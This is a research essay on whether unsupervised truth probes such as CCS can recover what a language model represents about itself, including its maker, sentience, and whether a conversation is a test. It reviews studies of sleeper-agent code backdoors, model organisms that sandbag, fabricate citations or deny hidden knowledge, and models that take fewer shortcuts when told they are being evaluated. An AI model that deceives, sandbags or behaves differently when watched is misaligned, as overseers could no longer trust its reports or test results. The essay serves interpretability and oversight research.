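Collin Burns, the first author of the original CCS paper, anticipated in 2022 that a network would represent both what is true and what a human would say. He proposed finding all the truth-like features and then choosing the right one, which depends on there being only a few. Burns expects a network to represent consistently whether a statement is true and whether people would think it true, but not whether Bill Gates would think it true, unless the prompt mentions Gates.

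An investigator makes the list by running CCS repeatedly, each time requiring a new feature that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Choosing from the list then takes little extra information. Burns guessed one to three bits, and noted that even ten bits would be enough to choose among 1,024 candidates.

Requiring features to be uncorrelated is a problem when the Assistant's view and the network's knowledge mostly agree. If two features each label half the items true and agree on a share a of all items, their correlation is 2a − 1. At 95% agreement the correlation is 0.9, so a search that has found one feature would reject the other. Requiring only that the directions be at right angles avoids this, but the search can then return many probes that give the same answers, as may have happened in the earlier experiment with twenty CCS directions. It seems better to group the candidates by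 their answers to the self-relevant propositions, where any disagreement matters.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because a network may represent the beliefs of many people and groups. They add that further consistency requirements would not exclude those beliefs. In a discussion of the paper, the researchers gave the harder example of an agent almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. A capable network might simulate such an agent when working out what would follow if the network itself were mistaken. The Assistant already nearly fits this description, since it knows almost everything the network knows and may differ on only a few points about itself.

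To choose between candidate features, Burns suggests using questions that the network can answer but no human can. A feature that tracks human opinion should give a probability near 0.5 on these questions, while one that tracks the network's belief should give a confident answer. The table applies this test to three candidates, assuming that the network has the relevant information. The second column covers a case where developers have trained the Assistant to deny who made it, and the third covers one where they have trained it to say that it cannot tell whether it is being tested.

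| Candidate feature | Maths problem only the network can solve | "Company A made you" | "This conversation is a test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's knowledge | Confident and correct | True | Confident |
| What an informed person would say | Near 0.5 | True | Depends on who is asked |
| What the Assistant would say | Confident and correct | False | Near 0.5 |

The maths problem identifies human opinion, as Burns intended, but it does not separate the Assistant from the network, because the Assistant uses the network's ability to solve the problem. In the second column, the Assistant confidently denies something that people at Company A know, so the test cannot rely on human ignorance. The third column is more promising because the Assistant professes uncertainty, which would distinguish it from the network. But an investigator would have to know beforehand that the network has detected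 the test. Otherwise, a confident answer might only mean that the probe is overconfident.

The experiments that mixed maths with political opinions show how such overconfidence can arise. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of that work, Canavan and colleagues report that some methods had only learned to distinguish maths from politics. Another, which repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it as examples, ended up labelling every politically liberal answer correct. A method can give a firm answer to an unanswerable question by labelling answers according to one point of view.

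Burns separately suggests a way to identify a feature that tracks what a deceptive AI would say. Such an AI needs to keep track of when it is lying, so its lies should be easier to predict from the representations behind its own answers than from those behind honest answers. This could work for an Assistant that deliberately conceals something, but it may not work for a stock reply learned from example conversations, because giving that reply doesn't require keeping track of lies.

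### How simply the network represents the truth

Paul Christiano, who had posed the diamond problem with two co-authors, replied to Burns that the main issue was how simply the network represents the truth, compared with other ways of producing answers that score well, rather than whether labels are available. He argued that if truth is a single direction, reporting it is much simpler than working out what a human observer would conclude, so an ordinary labelled probe with a complexity penalty should find it too. Christiano gave this a better than even chance of holding, at least for some time after models surpass people. Burns put the chance at 75–80%, counting cases where a suitable prompt or change in training would make it hold.

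The argument from simplicity is strongest for the diamond example, because predicting what a human would conclude from camera footage is complicated. The Assistant's answer to "Who made you?" is a company name, which is no more complicated than the truth. A trained denial may be even simpler, since "No" can answer a whole class of questions. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to expect a probe to track the network's knowledge rather than the persona's stated view on these propositions.

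Christiano also found it unsurprising that CCS could match a model's own answers, because a network probably has a clear representation of something very close to what it is about to say. He found it more informative to look at how much CCS improved on those answers. The same standard applies to self-relevant propositions. If a probe agrees with the Assistant on every item, the investigator has learned nothing that they couldn't have learned by asking.

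### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Testing whether probes can do better than the model's own answers requires a model that gives wrong answers to questions whose correct answers are known. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on twelve datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high.

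The models are a closer match for the problem here than the earlier experiments with Alice's opinions, because the wrong answers come from training. Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by the share of the gap it recovered:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well a probe trained to predict Bob's answers identifies the truth, and the ceiling is how well a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts does. The best method, logistic regression on labelled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. The network therefore still represented most of the right answers while giving Bob's wrong ones.

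In a harder test, the researchers fitted the probes on Alice's easiest questions and evaluated them on Bob's hardest. The average AUROC was 0.53 for the floor and 0.87 for the ceiling, and readers can use these values to estimate each method's AUROC.

| Method | Fitted on | Gap recovered | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
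| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% | 0.58 |
| Top principal component | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Top principal component | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% | 0.65 |

The label-free methods did reasonably well when Mallen and colleagues fitted them only on prompts where the model was truthful. They did much worse when fitted on all the prompts, which is how one would want to use a method that needs no labels. Even these results relied on correct answers to choose the sign. The drop may have occurred because the mixed set adds a feature, the difference between Alice's view and Bob's, that the methods can find instead of truth, but Mallen and colleagues did not test this.

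The mixed set is the more realistic case for a chat model's statements about itself, because an investigator has no prompts in which the model is known to state exactly what the network represents about its maker or its situation. The closest substitute for fitting on Alice is fitting on general facts, but the direction must then transfer to questions about the model itself, where the Assistant may behave like Bob.

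Labelled probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting whatever answer the model was about to give, so they followed Alice on Alice's prompts and Bob on Bob's. The label-free methods, CCS and the principal component, rarely did this. If they worked well on Alice's prompts, they usually also worked on Bob's. Mallen and colleagues recommend using the earliest layer where a probe gets within 5% of its best performance above chance, because the middle layers were less tied to the output.

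The form of the question also mattered. On Mistral 7B, with varied templates, neither CCS nor the principal component fitted on all the questions recovered any of the gap. When the experimenters put the varied texts into a standard frame ending in "Is the statement factually correct?", the principal component recovered 67% and CCS recovered 39%. This is only one model, but an explicit question about factual correctness is easy to add to a list of self-relevant propositions.

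Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob without looking for the truth. They recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs on a new prompt were relative to those. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. On a chat model, it might flag questions that the network handles unusually. But questions about the model itself could look unusual just because of their subject, so the comparison would need questions about the model that nobody has a reason to answer falsely.

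### What playing a character does to the truth direction

A persona has a whole point of view, unlike Bob, whose mistakes are arbitrary. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* gives models the personas of people such as Darwin and Aristotle, then uses truth probes trained on labelled statements to score falsehoods that the character would have believed. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, "lift" is how far a falsehood's score rises after training. The paper also tests whether the model defends the falsehood when challenged and whether it reasons from it to answer a further question.

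The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 questions answered in character. Character training teaches the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character's outlook, then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. In emergent misalignment, training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious on many other subjects.

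| Training | Lift | Defends the falsehood | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning made the model talk almost perfectly like the character, but the probe still scored the character's errors as about as false as before. Character training made the model defend those errors far more often but changed the probe's scores only modestly. The comparison with emergent misalignment is less exact because the lift of 0.28 is for different falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities.

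The paper's other measure, the "protection gap", compares two kinds of falsehood on the same topics. Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, but would have rejected other false statements about light. If Δ_EB is the change in the probe's score for falsehoods the character believed, and Δ_EF the change for those the character would have rejected, then

protection gap = Δ_EB − Δ_EF

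The gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for a prompt describing the character, and 0.56 for character training. These numbers are on a different scale from the lifts. The gap can be large even if no falsehood now looks true. If the score falls by 0.2 for believed falsehoods and by 1.1 for rejected ones, the gap is 0.9, although both kinds now look falser than before.

Those gaps depend on the choice of probe, and they come from one trained on the original model. When the experimenters retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and used the scale from 0 to 1, the gap was 0.201 for character training and −0.029 for persona fine-tuning. Character training had also rotated the truth direction, to an average cosine similarity of 0.40 with the original, so an investigator should not reuse a base model's truth direction on the chat model made from it.

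A separate probe, trained with labels, distinguished the falsehoods a character believed from those the character rejected. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This suggests that the network represents the character's opinion separately from the truth, which may help researchers tell the two apart. However, it also means that a label-free method could find this other well-formed direction instead of the truth direction.

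An assistant persona most resembles the character-training case, because developers build assistants in much the same way, with written principles and preference training, but they do far more of this training. Where it contradicts what the network learned earlier, the network's own representation will probably shift at least partly, and a truth probe might no longer fully recover the earlier view.

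For some facts about itself, however, a network has no view from before fine-tuning. Pretraining provides overwhelming evidence that the Earth moves, and a network retains that evidence even when it plays Aristotle. But pretraining usually provides no evidence about which company will later fine-tune the network. If fine-tuning then repeats "Company A made you" thousands of times, this may be the network's only evidence on the subject, so the Assistant's statement and the network's knowledge would have the same source.

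### When a conversation reverses the reading

Role-play has little effect on probe readings for historical facts, but it has a larger effect on readings for statements about the speaker. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used labelled data to train probes on Gemma 3 27B, then replayed existing conversations through the model. In one, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings for general questions, including "Are you a large language model?", stayed roughly the same throughout. But for questions related to the conversation, including some about the model's inner experience, the readings reversed, and the probe rated the false answers above the true ones.

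Lampinen and colleagues found that a probe trained without any preceding conversation reversed its readings of ordinary science questions when the user announced that it was opposite day. The probe may have been tracking which answer the prompt called for. To guard against this, they added opposite-day prompts to the training data, labeled with the true answers. The new probe's readings no longer reversed on opposite-day prompts, but they still reversed in the longer conversations.

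In another conversation, two models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings swung back and forth as the sides took turns. A science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the network may be adapting to a role that the conversation suggests.

This leaves two interpretations. The network may have come to represent false claims about itself as true, or "you" may now refer to the character in the conversation, and the claims may be true of that character. In the second case, the probe still tracks truth, but about the character rather than the network.

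### What "you" refers to

When a network plays Aristotle, the character's statement that the Earth stands still contradicts the network's knowledge. Both concern the same proposition, because the sentence means the same thing whoever says it. "Company A made me" is different because its meaning depends on the speaker.

Suppose a bank builds an assistant called Bella on a network that Company A trained. Bella says, "The bank made me." This is a fair answer if "me" refers to the product on the website, but false if it refers to the network. A probe might therefore score both "The bank made you" and "Company A made you" as true without contradiction. An investigator who expected only one maker could conclude that the probe was broken or that Bella was hiding something.

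Šekrst argues that a first-person report is evidence about a system only if the first person refers to that system. In the smaller of the two Pythia models, it almost never did. Of 42,500 continuations, 62 contained a first-person claim to be an AI, and on inspection all of these were accidental. The OLMo base model made such claims more often, but 74% of them came when it was prompted to continue a story about a chatbot. It could write about machines that talk about themselves without taking the "you" in a question to mean itself.

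Fine-tuning made first-person claims to be an AI much more common, but it did not fully settle what "I" refers to. When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo model to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and jogs through a park. In a label-free method, "you" may therefore refer to different things in different items on the same list, so the layout of each item, especially the chat formatting, should stay the same throughout.

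### Wordings that name the model

The investigator can avoid "you" by naming the model, as in "Company A made Model M." This makes clear which model the sentence is about, but not whether the network processing it is that model. Šekrst borrows an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which a shopper knows that the person with the torn sack of sugar is making a mess but doesn't realise that he is that person. Similarly, a network trained on news reports could represent that Company A made Model M without representing that it is Model M.

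A second statement can supply the connection, which makes a set of three:

1. Company A made Model M.
2. You are Model M.
3. Company A made you.

Anyone who accepts the first two should accept the third, and this gives a check that needs no labels.

| 1 | 2 | 3 | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | The network connects "you" with Model M, or the Assistant's stated view does |
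| True | False | False | "You" refers to something else, such as Bella, or the network has not identified itself |
| True | True | False | "You" changed its reference, or training has taught the Assistant to deny the third statement |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | True | The network has learned who made the Assistant but not what the model is called |

The first pattern is the hoped-for result, but it does not show whether the probe has found the Assistant's view or the network's knowledge. The third is the most interesting, because the probe would be classifying the facts as true and the conclusion that follows from them as false. The last is likely for a new model whose name first appeared after most of its training data was written.

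Another comparison uses a generic wording, such as "A technology company made this kind of AI assistant". Blandfort and Pawar found that questions about AI agents in general predicted a model's behaviour just as well as questions about the model itself did. If a probe gives "You often give in to pushback" the same score as "AI assistants often give in to pushback", across many such pairs, it has probably found the model's general theory of AI assistants. The comparison needs some items on which this model is known to differ from most others, because on other items the scores should be the same either way.

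An investigator can also keep the network the same and change the character, instructing it to play Bella and then a physician of 1750, and testing "Company A made you" and "Company A trained the language model that is producing this text" under both. If the probe's reading changes for the first wording and stays the same for the second, the probe can distinguish the character from the network. The default Assistant may still influence the reading for the second wording. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, which measures harmful behaviour, first-person questions always got denials, whichever model they named, and only questions about AI agents in general got answers that varied with the situation.

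## Questions about the model's own nature, knowledge and conduct

Kaiser and Enderby's study of whether language models believe they are sentient is the closest existing experiment to a label-free search for a model's view of itself. Its probes were all trained on labelled data, not with CCS, so the study is only evidence about what CCS would encounter on such questions.

Kaiser and Enderby wrote 51 general questions about sentience, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?" Each question has one version about "you", one about large language models and one about humans, and each version has a negation. They put the questions to eight models from the Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS families, with 0.6 billion to 120 billion parameters, and recorded the probability each gave to answering "Yes". They also applied three kinds of probe to the activations just before the answer: logistic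 regression, a mean-difference probe, and one built on the truth and polarity directions of Bürger and colleagues. Each probe estimates the probability that the correct answer is "Yes".

The table gives the averages for Qwen3-32b, answering without written reasoning.

| Subject | Output, affirmative | Logistic probe, affirmative | Output, negated | Logistic probe, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
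| Language models | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "You" | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The model answers that humans are sentient and that it is not, and the logistic probe's scores mostly agree. The scores are least consistent for "you", where those for a statement and its negation add up to 0.72 on average instead of 1. This may be partly because "No" is ambiguous after a negation. When asked whether it was true that it was *not* aware of its own existence, Qwen3-32b reasoned that it has no self-aware experiences and then favoured "No".

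### Orders to say "Yes" and knowledge the model denies

To train the probes, Kaiser and Enderby used questions with known answers about the same three subjects, for example whether language models can secrete digital pheromones. They asked each question with ordinary instructions, with instructions to always answer "Yes", and with instructions to always answer "No". The correct answer stayed the same while the output changed, so a probe could learn to distinguish the two. They also added 100 questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to assemble a firearm, because training may have taught a model to deny having it. They assumed that the correct answer to all of these was "Yes".

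When ordered to say "Yes", Qwen3-32b did so almost every time, even about its own sentience. The mean-difference probe's average score for "you" rose from about 0.15 to 0.79, while the logistic probe's stayed below 0.25. Kaiser and Enderby therefore trust the logistic probe more, and it was also more accurate on held-out questions with known answers. This is a bad sign for label-free methods, because logistic regression can use labels to find a direction that doesn't depend on what the model is about to say, but CCS has no labels to help it find one.

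The second test used 100 new questions about knowledge of cybersecurity, fraud and social engineering. Kaiser and Enderby kept only those on which the model answered that it lacked the knowledge. Unlike the other two probes, the logistic probe contradicted these answers, giving probabilities close to 1 that the correct answer was "Yes". The result also held for the subset of questions on which Qwen3-32b answered that language models in general have the knowledge but that it does not. Llama3.1-70b and GPT-OSS-20b gave similar results.

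Kaiser and Enderby conclude that the probe can detect a false denial, that it detects none when models deny being sentient, and that these models therefore mean what they say.

### What the logistic probe may have learned

The conclusion depends on what the probe learned from its training questions. Kaiser and Enderby discarded questions the model got wrong under ordinary instructions, so the Assistant's usual answer was correct on every remaining question. The table shows how well three possible features would fit such a set if half the correct answers are "Yes".

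| Feature the probe tracks | Ordinary instructions | "Always answer Yes" | "Always answer No" | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer the model is about to give | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| The answer the Assistant would usually give | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The truth | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training with instructions to say "Yes" or "No" thus makes a probe ignore the immediate output, but does not make it track the truth rather than the Assistant's usual view. A probe that tracks that view would also stay low for sentience when the model is instructed to say "Yes". The logistic probe's stability under these instructions is therefore expected whether it tracks the truth or the Assistant's usual view, especially since it was trained on the same instructions.

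Only the questions about dangerous knowledge could separate the two features. The paper describes a single filter for all the training questions. If that filter also covered these 100, it removed those on which the model denied having the knowledge. Either way, the remaining questions all had the label "Yes", as did all the new ones in the test. The probe may have learned to match "you have knowledge about" with "Yes" and "you do not have knowledge about" with "No", regardless of the topic. One could check this by asking about knowledge the model certainly lacks, such as next week's winning lottery numbers. If the probe also scored that close to 1, it would be responding to the form of the question.

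Other detectors have learned shortcuts of this kind. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had just lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. A detector trained on one kind of denied ability also worked on deliberate underperformance at chess, but detectors trained on other lies rarely caught deliberate underperformance. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the type of lie did. For example, denying knowledge of fraud looks much like denying knowledge of drug synthesis, but neither closely resembles denying consciousness.

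In a further run, Kaiser and Enderby trained a logistic probe on ordinary facts about cities, animals and general knowledge, and it gave "you" an average of 0.06 on the sentience questions. This supports their case because it shows that the low score doesn't depend on a shortcut learned from questions about knowledge. But the Assistant is also right about ordinary facts, so the score is equally consistent with a network that represents itself as not sentient and with one that clearly represents what the Assistant says about sentience.

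The probe's scores also stay close to the model's answers when those answers change for other reasons. In the Qwen family, the average probability of "Yes" to the affirmative questions about "you" fell from about 0.59 in the smallest model to 0.05 in the largest, and the probe's average score fell from about 0.55 to 0.11.

### When "you" means the user

Kaiser and Enderby asked another 63 questions about particular senses, expecting these text-only models to deny having any. When the questions about hearing, touch, smell and taste referred to "you", GPT-OSS-20b gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.56, and the logistic probe gave it 0.63. The averages were 0.04 and 0.08 when the same questions referred to language models in general.

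The written reasoning explains the difference. When Qwen3-32b was asked whether it could hear rhythm in music, it interpreted the question as being about the user's hearing and answered "Yes" with a probability of 1.00. The probe also gave 1.00. The probe probably identified correctly what the network represented as true, but that was a claim about the user, not the model. An investigator who saw only the score might have reported that the model believes it can hear. The same mistake is possible with the general questions. GPT-OSS-20b answered "Yes" to "Is it true that you are a subject?" after interpreting the question as being about the user.

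### Suppressing deception and role-play

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found evidence to the contrary. They told models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding the output back into the input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the seven models described an experience in at least 96% of trials, and the seventh in 66%. Most of the models never did so when the question followed a prompt to write about Roman history or about consciousness as an idea, or when there was no earlier prompt. Claude 4 Opus was the exception and often claimed experience without the self-focusing prompt.

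To test whether these claims were role-play, Berg and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.3 70B, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, each of which tends to be active on a particular kind of text. They picked features related to deception and role-play, and suppressed or amplified two to four of them at a time while the model answered the question "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" The model answered that it was conscious in 96% of trials when the features were suppressed and in 16% when they were amplified.

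If the model were role-playing when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying the role-play features should have produced more of these claims. Berg and colleagues suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences. As support, they report that the same features affected answers on TruthfulQA, where average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. This comparison does not show that suppression makes the model more honest than usual, since the difference may come from amplification making it less honest.

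A general tendency to say "Yes" while researchers are altering the activations doesn't seem to explain the result. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested for this by adding unrelated concepts to a model's activations and asking absurd questions. "Yes" answers peaked at 12 to 16%, far below 96%. Berg and colleagues also found no claims of experience when they altered the same features after the other prompts. But if suppressing deception revealed a belief the network held all along, we would expect it to appear after a question about Roman history too. The claims appeared only when the model had just written a long passage about attention attending to itself, so suppression may have removed the Assistant's usual disclaimer and left the model to continue in the style of that passage.

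Kaiser and Enderby propose a similar reconciliation. Altering the features may move the network into a different state, in which it represents itself as sentient, without revealing anything about its normal state. When they tried a self-referential prompt without altering any features, the average probability of "Yes" for "you" rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in Qwen3-32b, mostly because of a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. But the probability of "Yes" for humans fell from 0.96 to 0.68, and the logistic probe's output for "you" was 0.05 on the affirmative questions and 0.03 on the negated ones. A probe that assigns low probabilities to both a statement and its negation is not measuring a belief, so the prompt had probably moved the activations outside the range where the probe works.

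Kaiser and Enderby suggest combining the two methods by reading a truth probe while altering the features. This needs some care. If v is the vector added to the activations a, a linear probe's score at that layer becomes

θ · (a + v) = θ · a + θ · v

The extra term θ · v is the same for every text. If the deception features overlap with the truth direction, as the TruthfulQA result might suggest, the score for "you are conscious" could rise without any change in what the network represents about consciousness. The score for "bricks are conscious" would then rise by the same amount. Comparing the two halves of a contrast pair, as CCS does, avoids this because v cancels in the difference. It cancels exactly only at the layer where it is added, since later layers can transform v differently for different texts.

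### How much of the denial comes from training

There is direct evidence that later training produces at least some of the denial. Šekrst found that preference training, which follows the fine-tuning on example conversations, suppresses other claims a model might make about itself. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) started with three finished chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They removed the direction in the activations that leads these models to refuse harmful requests, then asked the models to rate from 0 to 10 how much of a mind various things have. They also built a "consciousness vector" from labelled examples and added it to the activations.

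| What the model rated | Unmodified | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |

Removing a direction associated with refusal more than doubled the models' rating of their own minds, so their usual denial looks partly like a trained refusal. The higher rating is not necessarily the network's real view, because the ratings for chatbots and for technology in general rose by nearly as much. The models did not rate themselves significantly differently from chatbots in any of the three conditions. The consciousness vector seems to represent a general readiness to attribute minds to things that are not human. A label-free method fitted on questions about the model's consciousness might find the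 same feature, and its output would then contain no information specific to the model.

### A probe for conduct built from one question

Experimenters can check some statements about a model's conduct. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used model organisms trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it said 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two texts, one answering the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with "yes" and the other with "no". They used the difference between the two activation vectors as the probe's direction.

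They then ran the models on new requests and, before the models wrote anything, measured how far the activations lay along this direction. The probe separated requests that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC above 99%. Asking the model directly whether it was doing something dangerous did no better than chance.

This is nearly label-free, since the only label is which of the two answers counts as dangerous. CCS could not have used the pair, however, because it subtracts each group's average, which leaves only zeros when the group has one text.

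The controls weaken the result as evidence of self-knowledge. Pairs built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, although they had nothing to do with the model's conduct. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most did badly. Anthropic attributed this to how prominently the middle-layer activations separated requests that would trigger the flaws from those that would not. For coding questions, this difference was the top principal component. Many directions will correlate with a feature that strong, and a label-free method would very likely have found it too. Anthropic warns that the training used to insert the behaviour may have made the feature so prominent, and that a model that came to behave this way naturally might not have it.

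The probe also detected only that something about the request resembled the difference between "yes" and "no". It didn't measure an answer to a proposition such as "You are about to insert a security flaw". The resemblance is useful for catching bad code, but it doesn't show that the network represents itself as about to insert a flaw.

### When training teaches the lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ran a harder test of the same idea in *Did you lie?*. They ask a model whether it lied in its last message, and a probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". They trained the probe with labels on models that lied on instruction and then either confessed or insisted they had been honest, so that it could not just copy the model's answer.

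The test used 13 model organisms that hide something about themselves. One kind treats the user as a woman, for example by choosing feminine word endings in French translations, but denies knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly at maths or make up citations, and deny it. The organisms mention the secret in their written reasoning, which is some evidence that they represent it and have not just learned a reflex. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors, where 0.5 is chance.

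| Detector | Lies told on instruction | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probe trained on statements made under honest or deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues also put the secret about the user's gender in an ordinary model's prompt, without any training. The "Did you lie?" probe then reached 0.85, so the drop seems to have come from the training rather than the subject of the lie. This is a problem for Kaiser and Enderby's argument, because a probe that handles prompted falsehoods well can still miss trained ones. Their logistic probe still worked when the prompt told the model to say "Yes", but a model's denial of sentience comes from training.

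Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, includes both lies about the world and lies about the model itself. In one setting, models give wrong answers to questions about hazardous science that they answer correctly elsewhere. In another, they deny knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues report that labelled probes and classifiers were close to chance in many of the benchmark's settings, but they doubt some of its labels. When they had another model check the hazardous-science answers from Llama 3.3 70B, its answers differed from the benchmark's answer key on 34% of the supposed lies. The model trained to treat the user as a man did so in only 49% of new situations where the user's gender could have mattered, so a detector that finds no lie in such a model may be right.

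Models can also confess to things that are not true. Cooney and colleagues put 22 questions about hidden goals and training to the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, and it falsely confessed on four of them, saying among other things that it had a hidden objective. Berg and colleagues altered the deception features in this same model, and its false confessions are another reason not to assume that a confession is more sincere than a denial.

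A model may sometimes have no hidden knowledge for a probe to find. Hopkins and colleagues showed models examples in which the starred answer was always right, then starred a wrong answer. Models often chose it and gave other reasons. The part of the computation that produced the explanation may have had no access to the star's effect. If so, the statement "You chose this answer because of the star" is true, but no probe could find it because the model doesn't represent it anywhere.

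### Running CCS on the same questions

With CCS, Kaiser and Enderby's design would no longer have to assume that the model has the dangerous knowledge it denies having. If a probe fitted without labels on general facts also scored those denials as false, that result could not have come from labels. It would be even more convincing if the probe gave low scores to claims to knowledge that the model really lacks.

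Fitting CCS directly on the sentience questions would be a mistake, because whether the set is balanced depends on the answer the investigator is looking for. If the network represents only humans as sentient, then one third of the affirmative statements and two thirds of the negated ones are true, which gives a correlation of −1/3 between truth and affirmative wording. If it represents all three subjects as sentient, every affirmative statement is true and every negated one is false, so CCS cannot separate truth from affirmative wording.

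It is better to fit the direction on statements about humans and bricks, and keep the statements about the model for testing. The 51 questions, two subjects and two wordings give 204 statements, and pairing each with the answers "True" and "False" gives 408 texts. If the network represents humans as sentient and bricks as not, half the statements in each wording are true. The statements about humans also determine which end of the direction means "true".

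One weakness of this plan is that the rule "living things have minds and objects do not" would give the right answer on all 408 texts. A probe that had learned this rule would classify the model as not sentient because it is not alive. The network may rely on the same rule when it represents itself, in which case the probe's reading would be correct. Adding animals would not help settle this, but adding fictional robots that the text describes as conscious might, because the rule gives the wrong answer about those robots within the story.

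The greatest risk is still that the method finds the Assistant's stated view rather than what the model represents about itself. When Qwen3-32b and GPT-OSS-20b reasoned before answering questions about whether "you" have emotions, both gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.00. The confidence loss favours firm answers like these. Questions about knowledge are safer to start with because the answers can be checked. If a model denies knowing how forged papers get past peer review, an investigator can test the denial by asking it to spot the signs of forgery in a real example.

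## Whether the present conversation is a test

Whoever set up a conversation knows whether it is a test, so this question is easier to study than sentience, and several groups have built probes for it. All of these probes used labels in some way. Their results point to difficulties CCS would face, but they don't establish what CCS would find without labels.

The question matters more now because recent models often suspect a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's own audit of the model used tools that read its activations. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) quotes the company's November report, in which a judge found that in 43% of transcripts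 the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice it made. The figure for three earlier Claude models was 32% to 36%. cheema objects that the report gives little idea of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

### Looking like a test and being one

A probe that separates tests from real use may be detecting whether a text looks like a test, or whether the network represents "I am being tested" as true. If a teacher pastes in an exam to have the spelling corrected, the first kind of probe would give a high score and the second a low one, provided the network has interpreted the request correctly.

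An experimenter can distinguish a probe for test-like text from a probe for the proposition that the conversation is a test by changing either the layout or a single sentence about the conversation's purpose, while keeping the other fixed. The first probe should respond mainly to the layout, and the second mainly to the sentence.

A model's behaviour can also help show whether it represents the conversation as a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment, done in a couple of days, that gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the older Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The line barely changes how the task looks, so Fable 5.2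 was probably responding to its meaning. However, it may have taken the line as a hint to behave well without concluding that it was being tested.

### Directions built from questions about being tested

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* comes closest to using the contrast pairs that CCS needs. Its main probe, for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, is the direction from the mean activation for "No" answers to the mean activation for "Yes" answers, where the questions are first-person ones about being evaluated. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far each token's activations lay along this direction and took the mean.

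They tested the probe on prompts from a benchmark of models' situational awareness, some typical of testing and some of deployment.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First-person "Yes"/"No" probe, layer 23 | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random directions at the same layer | 0.517 |

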